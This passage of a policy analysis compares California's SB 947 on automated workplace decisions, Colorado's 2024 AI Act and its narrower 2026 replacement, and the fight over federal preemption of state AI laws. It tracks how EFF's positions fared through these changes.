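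Manufacturers said that investigating every automated flag would be impractical for a company with thousands of workers, especially for routine matters such as attendance. To address their concerns, McNerney agreed in April to require a human check only when an employer relies primarily on the system. A later change let reviewers use the system's own data, which further reduced the burden on employers but made the check less likely to find an error.

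Supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. The decisions included raises as well as dismissals, so the survey doesn't show how many workers were fired by AI.

The Senate committee cited the case of a Mr Diallo, whose former manager had not renewed his contract in a new computer system. The software then locked him out and ordered his removal from the building. His bosses took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. The case shows why someone should be able to stop an automated dismissal, but SB 947 might not have covered it. The bill defines an automated decision system as one derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and software that issues orders when a record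 expires may not qualify. Diallo was also working under a contract arranged through a recruiter, so his coverage would depend on whether he was legally an employee.

Employers also objected to handing over raw data and outputs from proprietary systems, though the Chamber's coalition accepted that workers should get an explanation. This objection is stronger for a vendor's formula than for an employee's own call log. Legislators could have protected the formula and still given the employee a copy of her log.

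Local governments and the state both worried about cost. Based on similar legislation, the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the department that includes the Labor Commissioner's office to need at least millions of dollars a year to administer the bill. The final act allows but doesn't require the commissioner to enforce it. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) confirmed that the act creates no private right of action, so the dismissed employee would need an official to take up her case under it.

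### EFF's verdict

The April and 10 June analyses listed EFF as a registered supporter of the bill, which still allowed private suits at the time. The 23 June analysis, written after that provision was removed, named EFF as part of a coalition that sent a letter of support. The quoted part of the letter didn't mention private suits, and the coalition may have written it before the provision was removed.

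EFF counted the final version of SB 947 as a success even though it did not include a right to sue. On 5 November 2026, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento* (Alajaji, 2026) listed SB 947 first among the session's wins and called it and AB 1883, a companion law on workplace surveillance, "vital protections".

In *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant (2026) that this was "a breakthrough moment in tech policy", but that much remained to be done. A right to sue was politically possible that year. According to the Farm Bureau, which opposed both bills, AB 1883 lets employees sue their employers, and Newsom signed it on the same day as SB 947.

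## Colorado's AI Act and similar bills in other states

Colorado enacted the kind of general law on automated decisions that California has only debated. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024, but no one has enforced it. Legislators delayed it in 2025, and a federal court paused enforcement in April 2026. In May, legislators voted to replace it with a narrower law, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027.

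### What the 2024 Act required

The Act, as set out in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. The later versions of AB 2930 used much the same test. AB 1018 also resembled the Act, according to EPIC's *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

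Developers and deployers both had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. In the case of the tenant with the score of 560, the software company would have had to tell the landlord what kinds of data it had used to train the system, what the system's known limits were and how it had tested for discrimination. If the company discovered that the score had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known customer.

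The landlord would have needed a risk-management programme and an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of any major change to the system. It would have had to notify the tenant before deciding. If the landlord refused her, she could have corrected her data and appealed, with human review if "technically feasible".

A deployer with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the programme and the assessment if it used the system as intended and hadn't trained it on its own data. In return, it had to show consumers any comparable assessment the developer had given it. Oddly, this meant a small landlord's applicants might have been able to read an assessment of the score, while a large landlord had to give its own assessment only to the attorney general, on request.

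Insurers subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms and banks examined under equally strict rules counted as compliant. Companies could withhold trade secrets, but a deployer that did so had to tell the consumer.

Only the attorney general could enforce the Act. A company had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing or review and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

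### What EFF liked and what it wanted changed

Tsukayama herself has said little on record about the Colorado law, so the position here is EFF's. In May 2025, EFF described the law as "far from perfect" but credited it with letting people see how companies use AI to make decisions about them. By November, EFF was calling it "a limited but crucial step forward". It opposed any attempt to weaken the law or delay it further, and asked for a private right of action and the removal of a "rebuttable presumption" that favoured companies.

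That presumption meant that a company that complied with the Act's specific duties was treated as having used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. EFF warned that this might make it harder for a person to prove a discrimination claim. But the Act expressly limited the presumption to cases brought by the attorney general, so a tenant suing under Colorado's existing civil rights law would not have faced it.

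EFF's objection still holds in one respect, because the presumption could have made the attorney general's own cases harder. Consumer Reports (2025) also wanted the presumption removed, partly because it would "signal" that algorithmic discrimination deserved lower standards than other discrimination. That worry about how judges and companies might read the law is reasonable, but it is smaller than the one EFF described. Consumer Reports was more flexible than EFF on enforcement and would have accepted a stronger attorney general instead of private suits.

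### How Colorado replaced its law

Attorney General Phil Weiser, the only official who could enforce the Act, also had doubts about it. In May 2025, he told senators that the Act had "unintended and problematic consequences" and that they should delay it if they couldn't fix it that session (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*).

Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reported that Polis was worried about what the law would cost governments and businesses. He called a special session in August 2025, but legislators could not agree on amendments and instead moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

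The state's own experience gave the critics some support. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025), the official fiscal note on the delay, reports that state agencies disagreed about which of their systems the Act covered. The Judicial Department thought it covered software that assigns risk scores to people on probation. The department asked for the equivalent of seven full-time staff to comply and got half a position. The 14-fold gap suggests that nobody knew what compliance would take, although a budget request is not a measured cost.

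The AI company xAI then challenged the Act in federal court on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department intervened on its side. On 27 April, the court granted a joint motion, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court didn't rule on the merits and paused enforcement because a replacement was likely. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, wrote that the court "fully blocked enforcement" three days after the Justice Department intervened, which makes the order sound like a defeat for the state.

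Sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, by deployers | No |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
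| After an adverse decision | Main reasons, the system's contribution, and types and sources of data | The system's role, within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Report to the attorney general on discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | No |
| Chance to fix violations | A defence for companies that find and fix their own | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
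| Who can enforce it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The tenant's biggest loss under the new law is the assessment. She could still get the stranger's eviction record removed, but the law does not require anyone to compare how the formula treats different groups.

The new law is better in some ways. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". EFF had worried in 2024 about that kind of deference. The law's weakness is the phrase "commercially reasonable", which a landlord with thousands of applicants could use to refuse a review.

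The law also makes clear that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, and it voids contracts that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. So the tenant could sue both the software company and the landlord, though she would have less evidence without an assessment.

Legislators again refused to create the private right of action EFF had requested. They removed the presumption, as EFF had asked, but only because they also dropped the duty of reasonable care it was attached to. EFF has no known statement on the new law. Its ally EPIC wrote in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill repealed "significant portions" of the Act and delayed it further.

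Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers hiring, housing, lending and health care across a state, although the duties apply for only half of that year and existing staff can help. The funding is still better evidence for EFF's argument about overstretched agencies than EFF's comparison of Illinois and Texas, because it concerns the same kind of law.

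The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to Inform Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Rulemaking* shows that the department was already taking comments in July. xAI's pending case could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Read literally, the new act also postpones the repeal of the old one until 1 January, which would keep the 2024 duties in the statute for the second half of 2026. This probably matters little in practice because of the court's pause.

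### New York's bill

In its November article, EFF wrote that other states "must enact their own laws". It has no known position on the New York AI Act, though that bill comes closer to what EFF wants than Colorado's law did. The bill would require independent audits and allow private suits and enforcement by the attorney general, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 1169*. The state Senate passed it in June 2025, but it died in the Assembly and went back to the Senate, where a committee sent it to the Finance Committee in May 2026. EPIC (2026) testified in favor of the bill.

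### EFF's case against federal preemption

In May 2025, EFF (2025) opposed the proposed ten-year federal block on state AI laws, using Colorado as an example of what the block would put at risk. AI companies had lobbied that year to delay and weaken the Colorado law, and EFF saw the federal proposal as part of the same campaign. It also cited a Politico report that the federal push was a direct response to proposed rules in California.

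The Senate rejected the block by 99 votes to 1 (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). By November, supporters were trying to revive the idea through the annual defence bill, and EFF wrote to Congress against that attempt too. It objected to "punitive measures" against states as well as to an outright moratorium, and said its concerns would also apply to a separate bill or an executive order. It argued that such proposals favoured "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules".

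The defence bill attempt failed, as LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported, but President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. He could not repeal state laws by order. Instead, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, the order set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and took steps to withhold broadband and other federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. EFF had warned about this kind of punitive measure.

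Colorado shows how federal pressure can work without preemption. The Justice Department joined xAI's case, the state agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and within three weeks Colorado had a weaker law. Federal pressure was not the only cause, however. Polis had reservations when he signed the Act, and Weiser had asked for changes a year before the Justice Department got involved.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would let the federal government override state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). The ACLU said the draft would largely stop states from regulating AI developers and could block antidiscrimination requirements. If the ACLU is right, the software company's duties in Colorado seem more likely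 to be overridden than the landlord's duty to explain a refusal. EFF has no known response to the draft, but its objection to overriding stronger state laws would seem to apply.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't reasonably follow a different AI law in every state. In November 2025, Trump called for one federal standard instead of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, quotes that line in arguing that preemption will need bipartisan compromise. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticizes the order but accepts that differing state rules make compliance harder.

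An employer that uses the same scoring software in Colorado and California must apply two different tests. Under Colorado's new law, it must decide whether the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, in hiring and pay as well as dismissal. Under California's SB 947, it must decide whether it relies "primarily" on the score, but only for discipline and dismissal. California requires a human check before the employer acts, while Colorado provides for a review afterwards if the worker asks. The employer can obey both laws, but it needs two procedures and probably two sets of legal advice.

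Such costs burden small companies most, and the Future of Privacy Forum reports that industry groups made this argument against Colorado's original Act. The Act's exemption for small deployers partly addressed this concern, but those deployers still had to send notices and handle appeals, and small developers had no exemption based on size.

There were fewer state laws on automated decisions, though, than the word "patchwork" suggests. The NYU Stern centre counted at least 38 states with some kind of AI law by late 2025, but that total includes laws on other subjects, such as whistleblowers at AI companies. The Future of Privacy Forum described Colorado as an "outlier" because other states had failed to pass comparable laws. Much of the confusion also came from within Colorado, where companies prepared for a law to take effect in February 2026, then in June, and then for a different law in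 2027.

EFF's May 2025 post did not address compliance costs. A single national standard would remove them, but EFF's preferred federal minimum would not, because states could still add their own rules. The ten-year block, however, would have removed state protections for people such as the rejected tenant without setting a national standard to replace them.
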